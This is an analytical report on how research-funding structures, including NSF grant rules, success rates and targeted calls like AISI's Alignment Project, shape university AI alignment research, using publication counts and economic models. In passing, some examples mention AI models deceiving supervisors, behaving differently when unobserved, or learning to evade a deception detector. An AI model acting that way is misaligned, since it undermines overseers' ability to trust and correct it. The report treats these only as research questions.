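# How public research funding shapes whether universities do AI alignment research

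## How public money reaches university AI researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, even as the systems become more capable. Companies and non-profit groups do much of it, and many observers think universities do too little. A common explanation is that the way governments award research money steers professors towards other subjects.

### Alignment research at university scale

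The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for AI alignment research. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines this as work towards AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. AI safety research is broader and also covers robustness (whether a system keeps working on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), misuse, evaluation and the safety of particular applications. For example, stopping a self-driving car from misreading a defaced road sign is safety research, while studying whether a capable model will keep to its instructions when nobody is checking is alignment research. The boundary is fuzzy, so any count of alignment research depends on the definition used.

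Two of the projects that AISI highlighted from its first round are at universities. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using mechanism design and information design (the economics of rules, incentives and information) to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and to study what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Their work is mostly theory and mainly needs people's time. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli need chips as well as people for their work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether this makes it possible to steer training towards aligned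 solutions.

The third example, Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. The design has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A university group could try this pair of components on small models, but building the whole system is a bigger engineering job, and that work is happening outside a university.

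### The life of a grant

Suppose a professor at an American university wants to test whether she can detect a language model's false answers from its internal activity. She plans to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and study. She seeks funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency and a leading funder of basic research.

A researcher first looks for a funding notice that fits her work. In August 2026 the NSF (2026) released twelve, worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research and covering both long awards and short, quick ones. She then writes a project description of at most 15 pages. The NSF's *Chapter II*, the part of its grant guide on preparing proposals, also requires a budget for each year and up to five pages justifying it. If she has held NSF money in the past five years, she must report the results and list the publications,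 even if that work is unrelated to the new proposal. No grant pays for the time this takes, and Allen and Taufer (2026) point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the overheads universities collect on successful grants do not cover the effort spent on unsuccessful ones.

A program officer, the NSF scientist in charge of that area, then sends the proposal to reviewers. Under the NSF's *Chapter III*, an earlier version of the review rules, three to ten outside experts usually reviewed each proposal. The minimum is now two reviews, and the NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) lets agency staff write one of them. The NSF made these changes because a 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog and the agency had lost staff, according to a staff memorandum (NSF, 2025). The memorandum also lets program officers recommend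 an award without any panel discussion. A proposal on an unusual topic could benefit from avoiding a sceptical panel, but it would depend more heavily on one official's judgement.

Applicants for NSF funding waited an average of 6.49 months for an answer in fiscal 2025, up from 5.87 months the year before, according to the agency's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*.

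If the NSF funds a researcher's proposal, the money goes to her university, which administers it for her. Most of it pays other people, such as graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and technical staff. It can also cover her own salary, but normally for no more than two months a year across all her NSF grants, because the university already pays her to do research. The grant can pay for travel, publication costs and computer services, including time on cloud GPUs (the chips that run AI models). The NSF does not usually pay for general-purpose computers, and it pays for specialised scientific ones only if the project needs them and they are "not otherwise reasonably available". The university also takes a share for indirect costs such as buildings and administration, at a rate it has negotiated with the government.

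Under the NSF's *Chapter X*, which covers allowable costs, the agency does not increase a grant when salaries or other costs rise. A professor can move money between budget lines, such as from travel to computing, without asking. Changing the project's objectives or scope requires the NSF's approval, so a professor with a grant for computer vision cannot simply use it for alignment research instead.

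Hiring brings its own timetable. An American doctorate commonly takes five years or more, and a typical project grant ends sooner, so a professor who takes on a student with grant money will probably need another grant before the student finishes. If she applies for a renewal, she must explain how the completed work relates to the proposed work. That is a sensible thing to ask, and it favours staying on the same subject. (New guidance is due to replace the whole rulebook in early 2027, according to the NSF (2026).)

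### Other ways of paying

The grant just described is a project grant, one of six types of funding that come up repeatedly in the evidence. They differ mainly in who chooses the research topic.

- A project grant is a fixed sum for a fixed time to carry out a proposed piece of research. The researcher proposes the topic, and the funder accepts or rejects it.
- A targeted call is a competition restricted to a topic the funder has chosen. The Alignment Project is one. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, from which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.
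- A person-based award goes to a researcher to use freely, with no single project attached.
- Block funding goes to an institution, which decides how to spend it. Research England's "quality-related" grants to British universities work this way.
- A centre grant pays a group of researchers to pursue a shared programme, usually with more money and more time than a project grant allows.
- A compute allocation provides processing time instead of cash. The NSF's ACCESS programme approves small requests quickly and sends large ones through competitive review.

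Some schemes fit more than one of these categories. The NSF's exploratory grants, known as EAGER, are project grants for early-stage ideas. Since December 2025, the maximum award has been $400,000 over two years. In principle, these grants suit a professor trying out a new subject.

### How scarce the money is

Allen and Taufer report that in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants although its total funding held steady, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. The 19% figure matches the agency's own totals of 43,532 proposals evaluated and 8,377 funded (19.2%). At that rate, an average applicant has to write about five proposals to win one grant.

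The National Science Foundation (NSF) had made 6,200 awards in fiscal 2026 by mid-September, down from 8,600 a year earlier, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). The average for fiscal 2021 to 2024 was about 11,380 a year, according to the AAU, an association of leading research universities.

*美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Nature*, gives two main reasons why the NSF issued its fewest new grants in 40 years. First, the NSF moved $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its core programmes could not draw on, with most of it reportedly going to a "grand challenges" programme in fields such as advanced materials and AI. Second, it now mostly pays grants in full at the start, whereas it used to pay many of them in yearly instalments.

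The second change, paying for grants up front, can sharply cut the number of new grants for a while. Suppose an agency has $3 million a year and makes three-year grants costing $100,000 a year. If it pays in instalments, it can start ten grants every year. In the first year of paying up front, it still owes $2 million on old grants, and the remaining $1 million covers only three new ones at $300,000 each. Once the old commitments have been paid, it can again start ten a year. Part of the recent fall should therefore reverse if the budget holds. The billion dollars moved elsewhere, by contrast, changes who decides what the money is for.

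The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* followed 57 American computing departments that train PhD students. Their median spending on externally funded research rose from $6.6 million in 2020 to $10.0 million in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. From 2024 to 2025, spending at the 90th percentile rose by $17 million to $45.5 million, while departments in the bottom quarter saw almost no growth and stayed at or below about $5 million. Allen and Taufer conclude from these figures and the NSF's that more of the money is going to fewer, larger efforts.

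That is plausible, but the survey is only weak evidence for it. It covers only 57 departments, so the 90th percentile depends on about six of them. The median also rose 16% that year. And the survey counts all external money, including company funding, so it cannot show that public money in particular is concentrating.

Success rates are also low outside the United States. In Britain, UKRI, the main public research funder, funded 19% of applications in 2025–26, down from 27% two years before, and the number of awards fell from 7,606 to 3,567. These figures include grants to businesses, so they are only roughly comparable with the NSF's. UKRI attributes the drop partly to committing less money up front and partly to the government's spending cycle. Early-career researchers in Europe face even lower success rates. The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 Statistics* (2026)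 show 421 awards from 4,807 proposals, or 8.8%, and EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026* gives 12.2% for the previous round.

### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that funding structure "determines" what academia studies. Structure means the terms attached to the money: who picks the topic, how long the grant lasts, what it can buy and who reviews it. It does not include the amount of money. In fiscal 2025, for example, the NSF's total funding barely changed, but the number of new grants fell by a fifth.

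Allen and Taufer make the milder claim that when promotion depends on winning grants, professors "may reasonably pursue what is fundable rather than what they consider most important". Both have long experience of the grant system (Allen was once an NSF program officer), but they present this as a concern and call for surveys to test it.

A funder can change its own portfolio quickly. By August 2026, the NSF's directorate for the social and behavioural sciences had made 84 new grants that fiscal year, about 11% of its usual number, according to 文. They were mainly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, political science and economics received none. These figures don't show whether sociologists changed what they study. Universities still pay their salaries, and those who need only a library and time can continue without a grant. Funding is most likely to determine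 topics where the work needs students and computers, as much but not all alignment research does.

There are at least four other explanations for a shortage of alignment research in universities, if there is one.

Compute is the most obvious obstacle. A 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer found that a typical academic AI researcher had access to about four GPUs at a time. If compute is the main obstacle, we would expect universities to do plenty of theory and small-model work but very little on large models. We would also expect free GPU-hours to change what researchers study, even without any funding.

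Industry pay is another possible explanation for why universities do little alignment research. Universities may train alignment researchers and then lose them to companies. If so, career records would show many of them leaving after their doctorates. Better grants would do little to keep them, because the two months of salary that the NSF typically covers each year are paid at the academic rate.

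Career rewards may also discourage researchers from moving into alignment. Hiring and promotion committees look at publications and citations as well as grants, and a researcher who changes topics gives up some of the expertise and reputation built on the old one. If this is what holds researchers back, tenured professors should move into alignment more readily than untenured ones given the same funding.

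Finally, many academics may think the subject is premature or too vague to make good science. Surveys can measure this directly. A targeted funding call also gives some indication, because people who think a topic is empty are unlikely to apply. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project are evidence against the strongest form of this explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers can describe existing work in a funder's vocabulary. Both university projects described above put tools from the investigators' own fields to a new use, and it is hard to tell from outside how much such a grant has changed the direction of anyone's research.

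A grant can change what its holder works on (a treatment effect) or attract people who would have done the work anyway (a selection effect). The best way to separate the two is to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, some years later. The Alignment Project has 41 shortlisted proposals that it did not fund. If those unfunded applicants go on to do as much alignment research as the winners, that would point to a selection effect. Forty-one is a small sample, but the comparison would not require a new experiment.

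The explanations also overlap. Professors buy compute with grants, under rules that make buying machines difficult, and grants are one of the things promotion committees count. Evidence that compute or careers matter therefore does not rule out the funding system as a cause. The most useful studies are those in which only one term of a grant changes, such as its length or the freedom to change topic. Funders have rarely set up such comparisons on purpose. In October 2026 the NSF announced an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding research, though it had not yet advertised for someone to run it.

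## Counts of alignment research and of who pays for it

Grants can explain a shortage of alignment research in universities only if there is one. Several groups have counted papers, and in the main counts universities publish more on AI safety than companies do. But none of these counts cleanly separates alignment research from other work, and the universities' lead looks weaker the closer a count comes to doing so.

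### The widest count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts AI safety research very broadly. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Staff at the centre labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules for spotting safety articles, many of them keywords, and kept only the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. It used those rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

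ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author from 2019 to 2024, the latest period covered. These are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about 10% of all AI articles, which implies roughly two million AI articles overall. Safety's share would then be just under 3%. The previous edition of the safety figures, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, gave about 45,000 articles and a 2% share for 2018 to 2023. ETO improved its database between the two editions, so the rise from 2% to 3% may not be real.

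Carnegie Mellon has the most safety articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588). Seven of the top ten organisations are universities, and the other three are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Google (363) and Microsoft (326). By this count, academic safety research is scarce compared with the rest of AI research, but not compared with what companies publish.

The ranking of companies helps show what ETO is counting. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, comes eighth with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, although the tenth company, Baidu, has only 76. ETO's definition includes robustness, explainability and bias, so a paper on keeping a pedestrian detector working in fog would count. Alignment researchers also write many research agendas, which ETO excludes, and many papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem, which are unlikely to qualify. The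 count is therefore far too broad in some places and too narrow in others as a measure of alignment research. ETO warns that readers who care mostly about longer-term concerns may have a different body of research in mind.

Using the word "alignment" as the test doesn't settle the matter either, because two research communities disagree about what it means. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers on alignment from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers fall into two literatures, one about deceptive behaviour and existential risk and the other about social bias and present harms. The network has a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that the great majority of its links are within one community. An ethicist and a safety researcher could therefore disagree about whether anyone in a given computer science department works on alignment.

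### Six universities and five companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) with five leading AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It covers their papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025.

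The researchers started with OpenAlex, an open database of research, and kept papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They added papers from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAlex had few papers from OpenAI and none from Anthropic. To find the safety papers, they searched for a second list of words, including "alignment", "oversight", "privacy" and "testing", which left roughly half of the papers. They then used a language model to screen these, which removed about two-thirds and left 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability".

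Finally, a language model put each of these papers into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, post-deployment risks (such as addictive or manipulative products), ethics and bias, the safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy and governance, and privacy and security.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. The figures below use this adjustment.

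| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Other generative AI papers | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety share | 12.2% | 16.7% |

Strauss and colleagues label the second row "All Generative AI", but it evidently leaves out the safety papers. Elsewhere in the paper they give the totals as 3,578 and 1,527, which are exactly what you get by adding the safety papers to the second row. Dividing by the second row therefore gives the ratio of safety papers to other papers, which is about 14% for universities and 20% for companies. The safety papers' shares of the totals are about 12% and 17%, close to the 12% and 16% in one of the paper's footnotes.

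On either calculation, the universities published more safety papers than the companies, but safety made up a smaller share of their output. The difference in share is not enormous, since the six universities would have matched the companies with about 160 more safety papers in just over five years.

There are also reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, which at four or five percentage points is small enough for problems with the data to matter. Strauss and colleagues counted research blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic but not by professors, which favours the companies. They also describe no step for removing university papers about electrical transformers, and any that were mistaken for AI research would lower the universities' safety share. On the other hand, companies don't publish all their research, so the published record may understate how much safety work they do. Google DeepMind's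 published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons.

The choice of institutions affects the raw numbers even more. Strauss and colleagues could have doubled the academic total by choosing twelve universities, but there are few other companies like Anthropic they could have added.

Universities probably have a weaker position in alignment than the table suggests. Corporate safety research concentrates on alignment and testing, while ethics and bias research now comes almost entirely from academics, so excluding ethics and bias would shrink the universities' lead and could reverse it. However, the alignment category includes work on making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so even a company's paper on getting its chatbot to follow instructions better counts as alignment. Interpretability, which many alignment researchers consider central to their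 work, is counted separately.

The universities, however, published more than the companies on harms from products already in use, with 53 papers to 8 on misinformation and 53 to 9 on medical settings. Someone who thinks these are the urgent safety problems could reasonably conclude that companies, rather than universities, are doing too little.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, corporate papers average 78 citations and academic papers 22. With topic held constant, a corporate paper still had about 4.5 times an academic paper's odds of being among the most cited 1%. Some of the difference must come from companies publishing the models and methods that everyone else uses and cites. Still, when people in the field say that universities do little alignment research, they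 may partly mean that few of the papers they read come from universities.

Even deciding which papers are academic involves some arbitrary choices. Strauss and colleagues would count a paper by three Berkeley students and a senior author at Google as three-quarters academic. A study of foundation models discussed below would count it as a company paper, because that study classifies papers by their senior author. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, would count it as a collaboration. Among 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023, they found 1,919 collaborations, most of them led by academics. They also treated every institution that isn't a company as academic. That hardly matters for AI in general, but it would matter a great deal for alignment, where non-profits like LawZero would be counted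 as academic.

### Is academic work overlooked?

People who call alignment neglected often count the staff of organisations that specialise in it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* does this and puts the number of technical staff at 620 full-time equivalents. Such counts are likely to miss a professor who works on robustness but never uses the word "alignment".

The case that academia contributes a lot to alignment rests partly on the size of academic AI research, some of which aims to make current systems more reliable. Some of that work should carry over to more advanced systems. For example, a method for inferring what people want from their behaviour, or for reading a network's internal states, might still work on a much bigger network. So even if only a small fraction of academic work is relevant, it could add up to as much as a few hundred specialists produce. Universities also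 have many senior researchers who can train newcomers, while small specialist groups often have too few.

ETO counts about 56,000 safety articles over six years, or roughly 9,300 a year, most of them probably from universities. If one in 50 helps with aligning advanced systems, that is nearly 190 useful articles a year, a substantial addition to the work of 620 specialists. If only one in 500 does, the total is about 19, and the specialists get little help from the wider safety literature.

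Sceptics think the lower figure is closer, because much academic safety research doesn't address advanced systems. Researchers who correct bias in a credit-scoring model learn little about whether a capable AI agent will deceive its supervisors. Many popular methods for explaining a model's output make users more comfortable without revealing how the model works. Formal verification can prove that a program meets a specification, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "does not manipulate people". On this view, alignment needs researchers who are deliberately trying to solve it, and the by-products of other work won't be enough. Total paper counts can also be misleading, because if aligning advanced AI requires both robustness and a way of detecting deception, thousands of papers on robustness cannot make up for a lack of work on deception.

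The last point is the strongest, because it holds even if a good deal of academic work is useful. The rest of the dispute is mostly about what fraction of safety research carries over to alignment, which it should be possible to estimate roughly. Someone could draw 300 articles at random from ETO's list, remove the authors' names, and ask alignment researchers with differing views to rate each one for relevance to alignment. If the ratings show that a fair amount of robustness research is nearly relevant, a modest grant might be enough to turn it towards alignment. If hardly any is, funders will have to persuade people to change fields, which costs a lot more.

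### Who pays for AI research

Authors usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, and two studies have used these acknowledgements to work out who pays. Both cover AI in general, not alignment.

Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, traced the funding of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 51% of papers named a public or non-profit funder but no company, 10% named a company, and 39% named nobody. In machine learning, the branch closest to most alignment work, only 36% named a public or non-profit funder and 53% named nobody. (The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, because the database didn't have it.)

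Public money also comes from many places. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme was the most common funder in the wider network of papers that cite these or are cited by them, with 3% of mentions. Britain's engineering research council and the German Research Foundation had 1.8% each. With so many funders, no single agency could steer the field through its own rules, though agencies with similar rules might do so together.

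Company-funded papers have a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no named funder. This difference gives professors who need citations a reason to work on what companies will pay for. It doesn't show that company money makes research better, since companies can choose to fund laboratories that are already famous.

The paper's other findings are weaker. Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of those with public or non-profit funding. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, so it sets a higher threshold for a larger group. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while one with public or non-profit funding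 needed 893. They also say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but this figure comes from a correlation of 0.133, which must be squared to give the share of variation explained, less than 2%.

They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded work about two percentage points more than average. By the same measure, the other groups are even more insular. Company-funded papers do cite newer work, but the difference is only about seven weeks. Their references are 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for publicly funded papers.

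The second study covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and could identify the type of funder for 998 of them. Of these, 848 (85%) named a government, 291 (29%) a company and 102 (10%) a foundation. The percentages total more than 100 because a paper can have several funders.

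The 85% figure for government funding covers only the 998 papers, which are 15% of the sample. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 13%, if no other paper had government money, to 98%, if all of them did.

The papers that name a funder are unlikely to be typical, either. Public agencies commonly require grant holders to acknowledge them, while a Google employee has little reason to list Google as a funder. Of the papers, 1,425 have a senior author at a company, so the true government share is probably well below 85%. The share could be higher among university papers alone.

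Some papers may also have named a funder the study missed. Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract details from the papers, and in a check on a different item, the number of GPUs, the model found 116 GPU counts where human readers had found 172. Gnewuch and colleagues found a named funder in 61% of the papers they sampled. Their sample is older and broader, but it seems unlikely that naming funders became so much less common so quickly.

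In *A genealogy of AI safety*, one author's hand-built table of grants, government money for AI safety overtakes philanthropic money around 2023, though the table covers recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones.

### Why counts cannot show cause

A funding acknowledgement doesn't show whether a grant changed what researchers studied or supported work they would have done anyway. A paper on deception in language models could acknowledge the NSF in the same words in either case. The grant may even have been for a different subject, if it covered the stipend of a student who wrote the paper on the side. Counts of papers also leave out alignment projects that professors gave up on because they thought no reviewer would support them.

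Comparing universities with companies doesn't isolate the effect of grants, because the two also differ in compute, pay and career rewards. Comparing the six universities with one another wouldn't help much, since they all apply to largely the same federal agencies under the same rules.

Trends over time are a little more informative. ETO found that the number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, while the ordinary project grant kept much the same form. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that funding rules determine what academics study. But AI research as a whole was also growing quickly, and safety still made up only about 2% of it. Much of the growth could have come from new researchers entering AI, with few established professors changing subject. Only records that follow individual researchers could show whether it did.

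## Economic models of how researchers choose topics

Economic models can predict how strongly grants attract researchers to a topic, and which grant terms matter most, from assumptions that are easy to inspect.

### Why companies leave research undone

The usual case for public research funding goes back to the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow gave three reasons why companies do too little research. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure, because a researcher with such insurance would have less reason to succeed. A company that pays for a discovery keeps only part of the benefit, since others can learn from it or copy it. And a discovery costs almost nothing to share, so society gains most when it is free, but then no company earns anything from it. The shortfall is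 greatest for basic research, whose results are mainly useful to other researchers. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't run on profit and loss, need to pay for research.

This argument fits only some alignment research. A chatbot that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so its maker has good reason to pay for fixing the problem, and it keeps much of the gain. Companies sometimes have reasons to pay for basic research too. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, mentions keeping up with a research community and, in markets such as government contracting, showing buyers that the company is competent.

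Arrow's reasoning applies much better to a general theory of how training shapes a model's goals, which would help every developer, including competitors of whoever funded it. It also applies to methods for controlling systems more capable than any now on sale, since these methods bring in no revenue yet. Apart from the problem of copying, a developer may not have to pay for all the harm a misaligned system does to people who never bought it, and so has too little reason to prevent that harm.

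These arguments don't show that the money should go to universities, since a charity would also satisfy Arrow's condition. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalls that in his original paper he identified one specific advantage of universities and public laboratories, that they are more likely than companies to make their findings fully public. He had since come to think it simplistic to explain university research only as a remedy for market failure.

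Terence Kealey, a biochemist, argues that governments don't need to fund research because industry and philanthropy would pay for the research society needs. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this view "wrongheaded and dangerous". Philanthropists seem to have outspent governments on AI safety until about 2023, which gives Kealey a little support but doesn't show that they spent enough.

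### A rule for changing topic

Even if a government decides to pay for alignment research, professors may not want to do it. Suppose a professor is choosing between her current topic and alignment. In a simple model, she moves if

pG + R − S > p₀G₀ + R₀

- p is the chance that her application on the new topic succeeds.
- G is the value of that grant.
- R is the career reward from working on the new topic, such as citations and better prospects of promotion, expressed in money.
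- S is the switching cost, meaning the time, expertise and reputation she loses by moving, also in money.
- p₀, G₀ and R₀ are the odds, grant value and career reward for her current topic.

Suppose a researcher can apply for a $300,000 grant on her current topic with a 19% chance of success, the NSF's recent success rate. The expected value of applying is $57,000. An application for a £450,000 alignment grant (about $600,000 at $1.33 to the pound) with a 7.5% chance of success, about the rate in the Alignment Project's first round, has an expected value of about $45,000. The alignment grant is twice as large, but applying for it is worth about $12,000 less, before any switching cost.

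Now suppose the career rewards are equal and switching would cost her $60,000. (This figure is invented, but citation studies give some idea of the real cost.) Alignment is then worth −$15,000 to her, $72,000 less than staying where she is. The funder could try to close this gap in four ways.

| What the funder changes | Effect on the value of moving | Change needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
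| Odds | $6,000 per percentage point | From 7.5% to 19.5% |
| Grant size | $7,500 per extra $100,000 | From $600,000 to $1.56 million |
| Career reward | $1 per extra $1 | An extra $72,000 |
| Switching cost | $1 per $1 removed | Removing all $60,000 still leaves a gap of $12,000 |

A funder with a fixed budget and a fixed number of applicants can't increase both the size of its grants and the chance of winning one. Sixty grants of £450,000 cost £27 million, so with 800 applicants, the expected value of applying is about £34,000. If the funder instead makes 120 grants of half the size, the chance of winning doubles, but the expected value stays the same. Only a bigger budget or fewer applicants will raise it.

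A bigger budget also attracts more applicants. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), a review of the economics of grants, cites the 2009 American stimulus package as an example. Applications grew by more than the research budget did, so the success rate fell.

The calculation above assumes that the professor pays the switching cost whether or not she wins the grant, as she might if the funder expects preliminary results on the new topic. If she can wait for the funder's decision before switching, the expected value of moving is 7.5% of $540,000, or $40,500, and the gap shrinks from $72,000 to $16,500. Doubling the grant instead would leave a gap of $27,000. Dropping the demand for preliminary results could therefore attract more newcomers than doubling the grant, and it would cost the funder much less.

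She would still have to write the application. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey in which astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on each one. With a 19% chance of winning, that comes to about 610 hours per grant won, and with a 7.5% chance, about 1,550.

The rule's weakest assumption is that a dollar of grant money is worth a dollar to the professor, even though most of it goes to students and staff. If she values each grant dollar at 25 cents, the alignment grant's initial disadvantage falls from $12,000 to $3,000, while the $60,000 switching cost stays the same. Career rewards and switching costs would then matter far more than the size of the grant. This is at least consistent with evidence Carnehl and colleagues report from American medical research that targeted calls must offer more money than open competitions to attract the same number of applications.

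The rule also takes the list of possible topics as given. In a model by Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, questions close to existing knowledge are easier to answer, so researchers choose questions that are less novel than would be best for society. Grants that can be spent on any topic lower the cost of research and encourage somewhat more novel work, but they can't get researchers to attempt extremely novel questions. That may require prizes or grants with a set mission. If the most important alignment questions are far from what computer scientists already know, giving professors more money and freedom may not be enough to get those questions studied.

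### Manso's model of motivating innovation

A researcher who wins a grant may still prefer a safe method to a riskier one that could turn out much better. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how to pay people so that they choose the riskier option. Manso had company managers in mind, but economists have since applied his model to grants.

The model has two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. A familiar method works with a known probability, a. A new method has a lower expected chance of working at first, b, but if it succeeds in the first period, the researcher raises her estimate to b′, which is higher than a. To explore, she tries the new method first, then continues with it if it worked and goes back to the familiar one if it didn't. This gives her b + bb′ + (1 − b)a expected successes, compared with 2a from using the familiar method twice. Exploring is better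 if

b > a / (1 + b′ − a)

If a known method has a 50% chance of working, and a new method would have a 75% chance of working again after one success, the new method can be worth trying first as long as its initial chance of success is above 40%. The researcher accepts the lower initial chance because she can use what she learns in the second period.

The funder can see whether the researcher succeeds or fails, but not which method she uses or whether she is working. If it rewards early success, she will tend to choose the familiar method, which is more likely to produce it. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success on its own and rewards success in the second period. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the contract may even pay for an early failure, since failing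 is a sign that she tried the new method.

The funder also has to commit to these terms from the start. With a series of short contracts, encouraging exploration costs the funder more and is sometimes impossible. The threat of ending the money after a failure discourages idleness but also makes the familiar method more attractive. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the main idea in a laboratory and found that people explored more when the pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success.

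Applied to grants, Manso's model suggests long awards, no penalty for disappointing early results, and renewal based on what the researcher eventually achieves. But it assumes that everyone can recognise success, which is often untrue in alignment. Suppose a researcher builds a detector for deceptive answers and it works on every model she tries. One reviewer may call this a success. Another may object that a more capable model could learn to evade the detector, in which case the result shows little about the problem that matters. The reviewers may not be able to settle this before the grant ends.

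A funder that can't recognise long-term success can't reward it. It can still tolerate failure, but that alone doesn't give researchers a reason to work hard. It could reward citations, though these may favour familiar topics. Manso offers a partial solution, which is to base part of the reward on whatever the funder can observe of the researcher's actions. In alignment, this would mean employing staff who know the field well enough to tell a serious attempt from a token one.

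Vague goals strengthen the case for funding research up front. Carnehl and colleagues contrast grants with the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and awarded in 1997. A prize could work there because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Some alignment questions are precise enough for a prize, but many are not.

In Manso's model, a method's chance of success also stays the same while the researcher learns about it. Alignment researchers study AI systems that keep changing, so a method's success on this year's systems is a weaker guide to its success on next year's. Nelson makes a more basic objection to models of this kind, that people developing a technology often can't imagine the path it will take, let alone put a probability on it. In that situation, it may be more useful to follow Arrow's suggestion to start with a wide variety of studies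 and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in.

### Grant contests

Competing for grants takes time that researchers could spend on science. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) modelled this loss in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. In their model, each scientist has an idea of a certain scientific value and decides how much effort to put into a proposal. Better ideas make strong proposals easier to write. Writing also sharpens the idea, which in their examples makes up for a third of the effort, and the rest is wasted. Winners may also receive a private career reward, such as promotion, that adds nothing to science.

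The calculation is easiest when reviewers rank proposals perfectly. The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's formula to their example, in which the best possible idea is worth 1.

| Share of scientists funded | Average value of a funded project | Waste per funded project, no career reward | Waste per funded project, career reward of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

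When the funder supports fewer scientists, the funded ideas are better, but the waste grows faster than the value. With the career reward included, the contest that supports 15% of scientists uses up more science than it funds. That share also counts scientists who decide not to apply, so it isn't a success rate. Gross and Bergstrom didn't base these numbers on data, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size. The model implies that universities increase the waste when they promote people for winning grants.

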